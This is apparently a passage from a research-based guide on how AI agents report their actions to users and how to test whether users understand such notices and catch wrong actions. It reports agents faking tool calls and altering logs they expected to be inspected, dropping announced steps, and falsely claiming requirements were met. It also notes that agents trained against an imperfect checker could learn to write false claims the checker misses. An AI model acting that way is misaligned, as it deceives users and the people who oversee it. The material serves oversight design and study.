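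The 13 models were DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, MiniMax M2.5, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron Super 3, Nova 2 Lite, two sizes of gpt-oss and three Qwen models. All had minimal instructions, and a more detailed prompt might have changed their behaviour. Zhao and colleagues didn't run the undo test on the newest models they had, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, so we can't assume that those three share the older models' silence. When actions couldn't be undone, the three always looked up the second record and never acted without asking.

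### Building the notice from the log

These findings suggest that a model shouldn't write the factual part of a notice. The software around the agent can build most of the notice from the log in five steps:

1. The software takes the significant actions from the log, using the rules the developer set when sorting actions. The model can't remove any of them.
2. It puts the recorded values into fixed sentences. Amounts, recipients and dates come from the service's reply, not from the agent's request, because a purchase may fail or cost more than the agent expected.
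3. The model adds only the reason for each action, and a label shows that the agent wrote it.
4. Each statement links to the record that supports it.
5. The notice states what the agent didn't do or didn't check, wherever a user would otherwise assume that it had.

For the flight, some of the lines would come about as follows, if every fare search took place on one airline's site.

| What the log contains | Who writes the line | Line in the notice |
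|---|---|---|
| The insurer's confirmation, with the price, renewal and refund terms | Software | Travel insurance: $25 now and every year until you cancel. Full refund until 24 April. |
| The lender's reply and the card's terms | Software | I opened a credit card in your name. It costs $60 a year from next April. |
| A $30 discount, but no motive | Model | The agent's reason: to get $30 off the flight. |
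| Fare searches on a single site | Software | I compared fares on one airline's site. I didn't check other airlines. |

The first two steps depend on a log that records more than clicks. If an agent buys insurance by pressing a button on a web page, the log may contain only the position of the button. Either the software must also save the confirmation page, or the developer must require every payment to go through a dedicated tool that records the amount and the seller.

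Several research systems link claims to records. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) divides an account into single claims and sorts them by subject, such as whether the agent called a tool, what values it supplied, or whether a required action is missing. Software can check some of these mechanically. A separate model call compares a claim with its source without seeing the earlier conversation, which could bias the check. *LEDGER* (2026) connects an agent's claims to the actions and evidence behind them so that a person can review them. *HANSEL* (2026) picks out the web pages and passages a user needs to check a web agent's answer, because the raw log is too long.

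A claim about a result needs different evidence from a claim about an action. The record of a payment supports "I paid $380", but "Your seat is confirmed" needs a reply from the airline. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking any claimed result that no logged action verified. In the flight-booking case, the software could replace "Your seat is confirmed" with "I paid for the flight. The airline hasn't confirmed it yet."

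The fifth step can be taken too far. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims encourages them to leave things out. An agent that hedges every sentence avoids false claims but doesn't help the user much. Their example of a good report states both what a test established and what remains to be checked. The line about comparing fares on one site does the same.

The model's own sentences still need checking, and a second model can help. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and it was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. When they just asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. This result and the overly lenient judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rejected suggest that developers should test such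 a checker against human judgments before relying on it. Training an agent to satisfy an imperfect checker could teach it to write false claims that the checker misses.

Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether reports with evidence attached lead to better decisions. A link to a record might help users check a claim, or it might make a false claim look more credible. Whether readers catch false reports needs to be tested separately.

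### What the log can't show

A notice built from the log can include only effects that the log records. The log may show that the agent applied for a credit card but not that the lender's check lowered the user's credit score. It can record that the airline received the passport number, but not who else the airline gave it to. A developer can add a fixed warning for common actions like these, such as "This application may affect your credit score", but the notice will still omit unusual side effects.

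One log entry can also cover many actions. If the agent runs a script that deletes 200 files, the log may show a single command. A list of changed files, like the one in YoloFS, would reveal the deletions, but only on systems the software can inspect.

An agent also can't disclose a choice if its tools hide the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues also tested a search that returned only the first matching record, with no sign that another existed. With this search, even the three newest models acted in at least 93% of runs. They had seen only one reservation, so they weren't concealing anything. The log would also show only one result, so a notice built from it would be just as misleading. The remedy is a search tool that lists every match or at least signals that there are more.

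An accurate log can also contain someone else's mistake. If the insurer's site promises a full refund that the policy doesn't allow, the software will copy that promise into the notice. Naming the source, as in "The insurer's site offers a full refund until 24 April", at least shows the user whose promise it is.

The reasons given in the notice remain weakly supported, because there is no record of the agent's motive to compare them with. The software can confirm that a discount existed and that the agent received it, but not that the agent opened the account because of the discount.

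Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of systems that trace what agents do, found no established guarantee in the systems' descriptions that tampering would be detected. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident, investigated by METR, in which agents that expected someone to inspect their records experimented with altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A developer can reduce this risk by storing the log where the agent can't write to it and by comparing important entries with records that other companies keep, such as the bank's list of payments.

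## Testing whether people understand the notice

A notice can mislead the reader even when every line comes straight from the log. The flight-booking notice gives a yearly charge for the insurance and then a refund deadline of 24 April, and a hurried user might think the policy ends on that day. The designer is unlikely to spot this, because they already know what the line means. They have to show the notice to people who don't know and find out how they interpret it.

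### Why "Was this clear?" isn't a comprehension test

The easiest test, asking people whether the notice was clear, can miss misunderstandings because people usually don't know they have them. Someone who wrongly believes the insurance is a single payment, for example, will sincerely answer yes.

People are also poor judges of how much they have read. At a workshop that FTC staff summarised in *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (FTC, 2016), Mariea Grubbs Hoy described a study of the risk information in an advertisement for a prescription allergy medicine. In the study, 80% of participants said they had read at least half of this information, but an eye tracker showed that most hadn't. They had assumed that it contained things they already knew or that the risk was too low to matter.

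Signatures and clicks are no better as evidence of understanding. Heidi Johnson of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, told the workshop about an experiment in which people had to sign a sheet about their privacy rights and payment. The sheet also asked them to initial it if they wanted to hear about future paid studies. Everyone signed, but people who got the sheet at their desks were much more likely to initial it than those who got it at the payment window. Many people at the window had therefore probably signed without reading. A developer who counts taps on "Approve" is relying on the same kind of evidence.

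### A procedure for testing a notice

A developer can test a notice before release in eight steps:

1. List the facts that users must take from the notice, and set a pass mark for each.
2. Recruit people like the product's users.
3. Give them a real task, such as getting the agent to book a flight, without mentioning that the test is about the notice.
4. Show the notice as it will appear in the product.
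5. Remove it and ask what the agent did, to find out what they noticed.
6. Bring it back and ask them to explain it in their own words, to find out what they understood.
7. Describe a new situation and ask what the notice means for it, to find out whether they can apply it.
8. Fix whatever failed, and test again with new people.

For the second step, testers can follow the European Commission's guideline on medicine leaflets. According to the copy published by Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM (2025), they should try to include people who find written information difficult and people who don't use written documents at work. They should exclude doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The equivalent for an agent would be to exclude software developers, unless the product is for them.

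The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (FDA, 2010) recommends measuring participants' reading skills with a short test, because education level is not a reliable substitute. Sarah Farnsworth, whose firm tests such labels, told the FTC workshop that the FDA typically wants 20% to 30% of participants to have low literacy.

The guideline on leaflets calls for a full-colour copy on the same paper as the final product. For an agent, the equivalent is the usual phone screen, with the real type size and working buttons. At an earlier FTC workshop, in 2012, the researcher Jennifer King cited a study in which comprehension of privacy policies fell from about 40% on desktop computers to 19% on phones. A developer who tests only on a large monitor could therefore overestimate how well people understand the notice.

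The notice should also appear at the right moment in the task. In two experiments by Rebecca Balebako, people who saw an app's privacy notice before downloading the app answered fewer questions about the notice correctly than people who saw it after installation. If the agent will read the notice aloud as well as display it, the test should include the sound. Nathaniel Evans found that parents were worse at recognising a children's game as advertising when the disclosure used both text and audio than when it used text alone.

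The developer should score noticing, understanding and applying separately because each failure has a different fix. If people never saw the line about the insurance, it needs a more visible position. If they misread it, it needs different words. If they can repeat "every year until you cancel" but can't say what they will have paid after three years, an example might help.

Participants should be able to look at the notice during steps 6 and 7, as they can in the American and European procedures for medicines. Only step 5 depends on memory. An interviewer can explain to participants that the test is of the document, not of them.

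A good result on a comprehension test doesn't show how people will behave. The FDA warns that comprehension studies don't predict how consumers will use a medicine, and it recommends separate studies of actual use. Users who can explain a notice during a test may still approve a bad purchase when they are busy, so developers also need seeded-error tests, in which they plant a wrong action and see whether users approve it.

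### Open questions, closed questions and guessing

An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them answers to choose from. Closed questions are quicker to score, but people can get them right by guessing. If a share k of people know the answer and the rest choose at random among m options, the share who answer correctly is

correct = k + (1 − k) ÷ m

If 80% of people answer a yes-or-no question correctly, this formula gives k = 60%. With four options, the same score gives 73%.

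Closed questions can also suggest the right answer. The FDA advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as an option when it is the correct answer, because people who don't know may choose it just for sounding responsible. "Contact the insurer" would have the same effect in a test of the flight-booking notice. The FDA also recommends an "I don't know" option and a follow-up to yes-or-no questions, such as "Why did you say that?"

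The 1998 revision of the American standard for warning symbols discouraged multiple-choice tests because they are typically less accurate than open-ended ones, according to ANSI's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011). The 2022 revision removed them, as In Compliance's *ANSI Z535.3* reports.

Open answers take more work because someone has to decide which ones are correct. Farnsworth's interviewers sort each answer into categories that the firm has written in advance, which separate fully correct answers from merely acceptable ones. Without such categories, a developer who hopes the notice will pass may accept vague answers.

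Even open questions can't show whether people learned something from the notice or already knew it. Many people might guess that travel insurance renews every year. A control group solves this problem by doing the same task and answering the same questions without seeing the notice. If 90% of the people who saw the notice know about the renewal and 85% of the control group do too, few people learned anything from the notice, as with the plain AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment.

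A control group can also show which lines to cut. Florian Schaub and colleagues first quizzed people about a fitness tracker's privacy policy without showing it to them. They then made a medium version, which left out the terms that at least 85% of people already knew, and a short version, which left out those that at least 70% knew. The short version informed people significantly less well than the medium and full versions, so the 70% cutoff probably removed too much.

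The FDA's comprehension studies have no control group because they check whether enough people understand a label, whatever the source of their knowledge. A developer who wants to replace an existing notice can use the old version as the control. Susan Kleimann's team did this with US mortgage forms. After 18 rounds of interviews to improve the new forms, they tested either the old or the new ones on 858 people at 20 locations.

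### Pass marks for medicines and warning symbols

Three fields that test comprehension routinely have different pass marks.

| What is tested | Pass mark | Number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine leaflets in the EU | 16 of 20 people find the information and answer correctly, on every question | 20 for the final version, plus a pilot |
| Labels of non-prescription medicines in the US | No fixed percentage; the maker sets a target for each main message and has to show that comprehension exceeds it | Depends on the target |
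| Warning symbols in the US | 85% correct, with no more than 5% critical confusions | The standard has a conversion table for fewer than 50 |

The European figure comes from requiring that at least 90% of participants find the information and that 90% of those show they understand it. Multiplying the two gives 81%, or about 16 people out of 20. The 16 can be different people for each question, but AKPPM states explicitly that testers can't combine the results of different questions.

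The guideline offers this procedure as an example and allows other methods with other criteria, but regulators do use it. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, sets the same pass mark and requires 12 to 15 open questions, a pilot, and at least two rounds of testing with ten people each.

The FDA wants the target for each main message to reflect the medical consequences of misunderstanding it. The maker has to set the target before the study, and the whole 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in who took part, has to lie above it, so just reaching the target in the sample isn't enough.

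For warning symbols, a critical confusion is a misreading that could put someone in danger, such as mistaking a "no entry" sign for an exit sign. The foreword of the ANSI standard confirms the 85% figure. Michael Wogalter, another speaker at the 2016 FTC workshop, gave the 5% limit. IIID's *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* attributes both figures to a draft of the standard and warns that some messages are very unlikely to reach 85%.

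No law applies these pass marks to agents, but a developer can borrow from all three by requiring every question to pass, setting higher targets for more harmful mistakes, and counting dangerous misreadings separately. The research can't determine how many users a company may leave misinformed. King told the 2012 workshop that this is a policy question.

### Four questions about the flight booking

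Suppose a developer tests the adequate version of the flight-booking notice from the section on plain language. Participants have the agent book a flight on 10 April, then the notice appears on their phones. The developer requires strong evidence that at least 80% of users would answer each question correctly, and allows a critical confusion rate of at most 5%.

| Question | Correct | Wrong | Critical confusion |
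|---|---|---|---|
| With the notice out of sight: "What did the agent do for you?" | Mentions the flight, the credit card and the insurance | Leaves out either the card or the insurance | "It booked my flight", and nothing else |
| "Suppose you do nothing about the insurance. Will it cost you anything more? If so, when?" | Yes, in a year or next April | "Yes" with no date, or with a wrong one such as 24 April this year | "No, I've already paid for it" |
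| "It is 20 April and you don't want the insurance. What can you do, and how much will it have cost you?" | Cancel it and pay nothing, because the $25 comes back | Cancel it but lose the $25 | "It's too late to do anything" |
| "Dana gets the same notice and closes the card that day. Could it still affect her mortgage application next month? Why?" | Yes, because the card application stays on her credit record | "Yes" with no reason, or with a wrong one such as the yearly fee | "No, because she closed it" |

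An answer of "I don't know" counts as wrong, but the developer should record it separately, because a user who knows they are unsure can reread the notice.

The question about what the agent did has to come first because the others mention the card and the insurance. The rest can come in random order, as the European guideline recommends. They avoid the words "renew" and "every year" so that people can't answer by finding the same words in the notice. Asking "When does the insurance renew?" would also reveal that it renews.

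In an invented example, four of the first ten people tested answer the question about further costs with "24 April". When asked why, they say it was the only date on that line. The developer changes the line to "$25 now and $25 every April until you cancel. Cancel by 24 April this year to get your first $25 back." Ten new people then read the new version, and nine answer correctly. A multiple-choice question might not have revealed the problem, because the developer would have had to think of including 24 April as a wrong answer.

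### How many people to test

Nine correct answers out of ten is encouraging, but with so few people it could easily be luck. The Wilson interval is a standard way of calculating which true percentages are reasonably compatible with a result. If n people take part and a share p of them answer correctly, the 95% interval runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

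Each of the first two results below is 90% correct, but they support different claims.

| Correct answers | 95% Wilson interval | Supports a claim of at least 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | No |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | Yes |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | No |

With 20 people, all 20 would have to answer correctly to support the claim, because with 19 correct answers the interval would start at 76%. With 100 people, 88 correct answers are enough. If 90% of all users would understand the notice, a test of 100 people has about an 80% chance of getting at least 88 correct answers. The FDA recommends studies large enough to have an 80% to 90% chance of passing if the label is as good as its maker expects.

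Meeting the European pass mark of 16 out of 20 is therefore weak evidence about the whole population. A line that only 70% of people understand has about a 24% chance of passing. However, the guideline describes user testing as a development tool, and small tests are good at finding serious faults. If 30% of users share a misreading, a test of ten people has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including at least one of them. A developer can use small rounds to improve the notice and one larger test to decide whether it is ready.

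Critical confusions need particular care because they are rare. If one of 100 participants makes the dangerous mistake, the confidence interval for its rate extends up to 5.4%. A test of this size can therefore support a claim that fewer than 5% of users would make the mistake only if no participant makes it.

### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose the developer had skipped the interviews and tested the original wording on 100 people. The four questions, in the order of the table, might have got 97, 55, 96 and 92 correct answers. The average is 85%, which matches the pass mark for warning symbols. But 45 people don't know when the insurance will next cost them money, and answering correctly about the credit card doesn't prepare them for that charge.

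Averaging also lets developers raise a score without improving the notice. If the developer added four easy questions, such as where the flight is going, and everyone got them right, the average would rise to 92.5%. The European guideline forbids including easy or trivial questions just to ensure success.

An overall average can also hide poor understanding in one group. If 90 of 100 participants answer a question correctly, that could mean 76 of 80 confident readers and only 14 of 20 people who read with difficulty. The FDA wants results for people with low literacy reported separately, from a sample large enough to judge them. Twenty people are too few, since 14 correct answers give a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 85%.

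### What eye tracking can and can't establish

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment on shopping agents that used an eye tracker, which records where someone looks on a screen and for how long. Its analysis covers 72 adults who did three short shopping tasks on a mock website without paying for anything. In some tasks, the assistant only recommended products and options. In others, it added products to the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping, and the participant could undo its choices. About half the participants saw brief messages, while the rest also saw a preview of each action and a short reason for it.

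People who saw the previews and reasons spent a larger share of their time looking at the chat, where the messages appeared. The difference was about 5 percentage points when the assistant only made recommendations and larger when it acted. After the assistant acted, they looked at the updated cart or controls about a third of a second sooner. They weren't measurably less likely to undo or change its choices.

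This is good evidence that the messages affected where people looked. In testing a notice, gaze data is most useful when it shows that people did not look, because a user can't have read a line their eyes never reached. An eye tracker can also show whether users looked at the notice before pressing a button and whether they checked the result afterwards.

Gaze can't show whether people understood what they saw. Someone may look at a line for a long time because it is interesting or because it makes no sense. In this experiment, the fuller messages were also longer, so people would have needed more time to read them even if they learned nothing. Among people who got the fuller messages, those who looked at the chat more when the assistant acted tended to trust the assistant more. This pattern didn't appear among people who got the brief messages, so the same amount of looking may have had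 different causes.

The researchers measured understanding only by asking participants how much they agreed that they understood what the assistant did and why, which is a version of "Was this clear?" One average rating in the paper is 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. A question such as "What shipping did the assistant choose, and what does it cost?" would have tested understanding directly.

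We also can't tell whether the faster checks were better. People may have known what to look for, or they may have glanced at the cart and moved on. We can't tell which from the number of changes they made, since someone might change the shipping to correct a mistake or because they prefer another option.

The equipment also limits the conclusions. This eye tracker was accurate to between 0.5 and 1 degree, or roughly 0.5 to 1 centimetre at a viewing distance of 60 centimetres. It can distinguish a look at the chat from a look at the cart, but often can't distinguish a look at the line about the insurance from a look at the line below it. A developer who wants to know whether people noticed the insurance can ask them what the agent did, which is cheaper and more precise.

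### When firms have to test

In *Beyond “Clear and Conspicuous”*, the lawyer Donnelly McDowell (2016) reports that US speakers at the 2016 workshop praised testing but did not suggest that the law requires it. McDowell still advises companies to consider testing risky claims, because they need evidence for what an advertisement conveys.

In the UK, the Consumer Duty requires financial firms to test their customer communications where appropriate. The current rule, in the FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, covers firms that produce, approve or distribute these communications, even if they have no direct relationship with the customer. *The Consumer Duty* (FCA, 2024) explains that testing is mainly a job for the firm that writes or can change a communication. If an agent passes on a lender's terms in its own words, the lender's tests of the original wording would reveal little about the agent's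 version.

Firms also have to correct the problems they find. If better wording isn't enough, they may have to change the product or the way they sell it. For example, if most users still misunderstood the credit card after several rewrites of the notice, a firm under this duty might have to stop its agent from opening cards without being asked.

Many firms seem to need better testing of whether customers understand their communications. In March 2026, the FCA published a review of how firms approach customer understanding, and A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on approach to consumer understanding outcome* (2026) lists weak evidence of testing among the problems it found. According to FIN's *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome*, the regulator surveyed 38 firms and counted testing both before and after launch as good practice. Forvis Mazars' *FCA consumer understanding*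 adds that good firms measure comprehension, not just customers' opinions or activity.

### Cost, samples and gaming

The cost of testing depends on the method. McDowell notes that it can be beyond the means of many businesses, and a small company might reasonably prefer to spend the money on making its agent more reliable. But Elizabeth Howlett told the FTC workshop that she could collect the data for an online study in an afternoon. Kleimann considered even a few interviews with employees or people in a coffee shop useful, as long as the tester keeps in mind who was interviewed. "It is better to test any way than to not test", she said. In its review *Consumer understanding*, the FCA also accepts testing in proportion to a firm's size.

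The cost objection is stronger for agents in one respect, because nobody can test every message a model writes. One partial answer comes from European medicines regulators, who let a company refer to tests of an existing leaflet if the new one is similar enough in content, layout and style. HALMED calls this a "bridging report". A developer who uses fixed sentences could likewise test the insurance line once and reuse it for other insurers and prices. A new kind of action, such as signing a lease, would need a new test. For text the model writes freely, the developer can only test a sample of real messages and test again when the model changes.

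A second objection is that the participants may not resemble the users. People who do online studies for money often read instructions and may be unusually good at it. Researchers at the workshop defended the quality of such data, and Colin Campbell had found nearly identical results from paid online workers and consumer panels. But people in both groups are comfortable with online surveys. A developer can recruit some participants elsewhere, for example at community centres, and report their results separately. Inviting a random sample of actual users would be better, although those who accept may be more interested than the rest.

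The most serious objection to testing is that companies can game it. A company can write easy questions, repeat the test until the notice passes by luck, or display the notice far more prominently in the test than in the product. Rules can prevent some of this. European regulators require companies to submit their questions, the answers and every version of the leaflet they tested. A regulator could also have someone else write the questions. But a company can still pass an honest test and then surround the notice with a cheerful message that distracts from it.

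The law professor Lauren Willis argues in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015) and *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2017) that regulators can't rely on disclosures that worked in a laboratory, because firms will find ways to undermine them once the study ends. Willis proposes that regulators instead require firms to show that enough of their actual customers understand the important facts about what they have bought. Firms could choose how to achieve this, including by making the product simpler.

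An independent tester could contact a random sample of the flight-booking agent's users a few days after it bought insurance for them, and ask whether they have any insurance and whether it will cost them more. A well-designed notice would fail this test if nobody read it, and so would a clear notice beside a distracting offer. The test would also give the company a reason to ask before adding insurance, since users who chose it themselves are more likely to know they have it.

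The proposal has some difficulties. Customers forget things they once understood, so the result depends on how soon the tester asks. A firm might coach its customers on the expected answers or avoid those likely to do badly. Someone also has to decide which facts matter and how many customers must know them. Even without a law, though, a developer can apply the basic idea by asking a few users each week what their agent did and comparing their answers with the log.

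## Testing whether people catch a wrong action

A user who would pass a comprehension test can still miss a wrong action, because in ordinary use nobody asks them about the notice. To catch unwanted insurance, they have to look at the notice unprompted, remember what they asked for, see the difference and decide it is worth stopping for.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* measured both understanding and decisions. Its 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's requests on one of four approval screens. With the most effective screen, they answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly but still approved 24% of the requests that broke the user's instructions. Misunderstanding may explain many of those approvals, but a developer couldn't have predicted the approval rate from the comprehension score alone.

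### How a seeded-error test works

In a seeded-error test, the tester plants a wrong action and sees whether people stop or correct it. For the flight-booking agent, participants could ask for a Tuesday flight under $400 with no extras. In some sessions the agent proposes a Wednesday flight or adds insurance, and in others it proposes exactly what they asked for. The tester then calculates two error rates:

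- Wrong actions let through: the share of planted wrong actions that people approve or fail to undo.
- Right actions stopped: the share of correct actions that people refuse or reverse.

Participants need clear instructions, or the tester can't say which actions are wrong. Some of the correct actions should look unusual, such as a booking with an unfamiliar airline, so that people can't do well by refusing anything odd. The test should use dummy accounts, and the tester should explain the planted errors to participants afterwards.

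The invented results below show why the test needs both rates. The last two columns assume that 20 of every 1,000 actions are wrong.

| Design | Wrong actions let through | Right actions stopped | Wrong actions let through per 1,000 | Right actions stopped per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 |
| Red "This may be dangerous" warning on every prompt | 10% | 80% | 2 | 784 |
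| Prompt that names the effect | 25% | 10% | 5 | 98 |

The red warning would score best in a test with only wrong actions, because people who see it refuse nearly everything, including four out of five of the actions they asked for. In a real product, they would soon give up on the agent or learn to ignore the warning.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, look at human oversight through signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how ready they are to say no. The usual measure of telling things apart is

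d′ = z(share of wrong actions stopped) − z(share of right actions stopped)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who refuses at random scores 0, however often they refuse. In the table, the plain prompt scores 1.4, the red warning 0.4 and the prompt that names the effect 2.0.

The same formula helps interpret the results of the approval study. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices.

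| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

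As the screens improved, people became better at telling the requests apart and more willing to refuse. Most of the gain came from showing more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each screen.

Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than most users would see. If only 20 in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, they would stop about six more unsafe requests with the last screen than with the first, but also about 57 more legitimate ones. That would be worthwhile only if an unsafe action does more than nine times the harm of a needless refusal. People who rarely see a bad request would probably also be less alert, so a test with many planted errors is likely to overstate how well the design works.

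### Feeling careful and being careful

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the error.

In an October 2026 study, 36 people with at least basic programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks didn't catch. In the remaining two, it had a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. One of the silent defects made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them.

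Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). There is no comparable figure for blatant defects because participants couldn't move on until the checks passed. The paper also doesn't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right.

Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) in which they missed the defect. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, averaging 3.5 for missed defects and 4.1 for fixed ones. But these ratings were mainly useful for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because a high rating from one person didn't mean they had checked more than someone else.

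Most participants did check something, as this breakdown of the silent-defect tasks shows.

| What the participant did | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

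The biggest loss came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. A user who opens the flight-booking agent's log and scrolls to the bottom is also checking too generally. A product that counts how often people open the log would record this as oversight, even if the user never saw the line about insurance.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably predicted who would find a defect.

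In the study, detection ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so a test with a single planted error is a poor guide to how often people catch errors in general. People seem to become more alert after they notice a failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is very uncertain. Still, a tester who plants errors close together may be measuring suspicion that wouldn't exist in normal use.

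### An interface that raised confidence

One remedy is to organise the agent's work so that errors are easier to find. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this with Microsoft's Magentic-UI agent in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants asked the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

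The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and showed the agent's assumptions. Every item linked to the relevant step or screenshot. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
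| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The gain in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They did better overall only because they rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. They also felt surer about the wrong answers they accepted with the new display. The accuracy figures alone would not show this pattern, though the study is too small to rule out a real benefit.

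Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The marks relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed it as met. In their second study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. They identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed. A list such as "Compared fares ✓ Chose a flight ✓ Paid ✓" could reassure the flight-booking user in the same way, even though it doesn't mention the credit card.

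### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people supervise an agent on mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into a choice, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data. The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves. In eight others, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent at work and could let it continue or stop it.

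According to the paper's text, fewer people fell for the manipulation when supervising than when acting on their own in 14 of 16 tasks. The paper's table shows only ten such tasks. In four others, everyone avoided the manipulation either way, and in the remaining two, supervisors did worse. The largest improvement was for the pre-ticked box, which 33% avoided on their own and 80% avoided as supervisors.

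Some of the supervisors' success was due to Operator, which in an earlier test without supervisors had avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those five, the supervisors' success ranged from 25% to 82%. Supervisors also often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Every site contained a manipulation, so ending a task early never counted against them. Any test that contains only wrong actions has this weakness, because a supervisor who stopped every task would get a perfect score.

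Watching the agent also made people miss things. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the display changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice. Several looked only at the product the agent picked, not the alternatives. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. These results show one reason: following the agent can take up the attention needed to judge it.

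### How developers check in practice

In real work, people may not watch at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They rarely followed an agent live, and mostly reviewed the result afterwards. To save time, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
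- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Each shortcut saves effort, but research on agents gives reasons to distrust the first two. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents drop some of the steps they announce, and the silent defects in the eye-tracking study all passed the automatic checks. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is also risky because people then rely on it most where they are least able to notice a mistake.

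The developers checked more carefully when more was at stake. One read every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* also varied how much they checked, depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. Several skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it.

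A designer can plan for these shortcuts. If users judge the work by the plan, the notice should list every departure from it. If they treat "all checks passed" as a guarantee, the notice should also list what nobody checked. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers do, so habits may differ elsewhere.

### What to watch after release

A company can't measure its error rates in ordinary use, because it doesn't know which actions each user considers wrong. It can watch for indirect signs, but each has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

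| What the company sees | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve nearly every action of some type | The agent proposes what they want | They approve without reading |
| Decisions get faster | Users have learned where to look | They have stopped looking |
| Few users undo anything | The actions were right | Users don't know what happened, or can't find the button |
| Few users complain | Little goes wrong | The harm hasn't surfaced, or users blame themselves |
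| Most users who answer a follow-up question know what the agent did | The notice works | Only attentive users answered |

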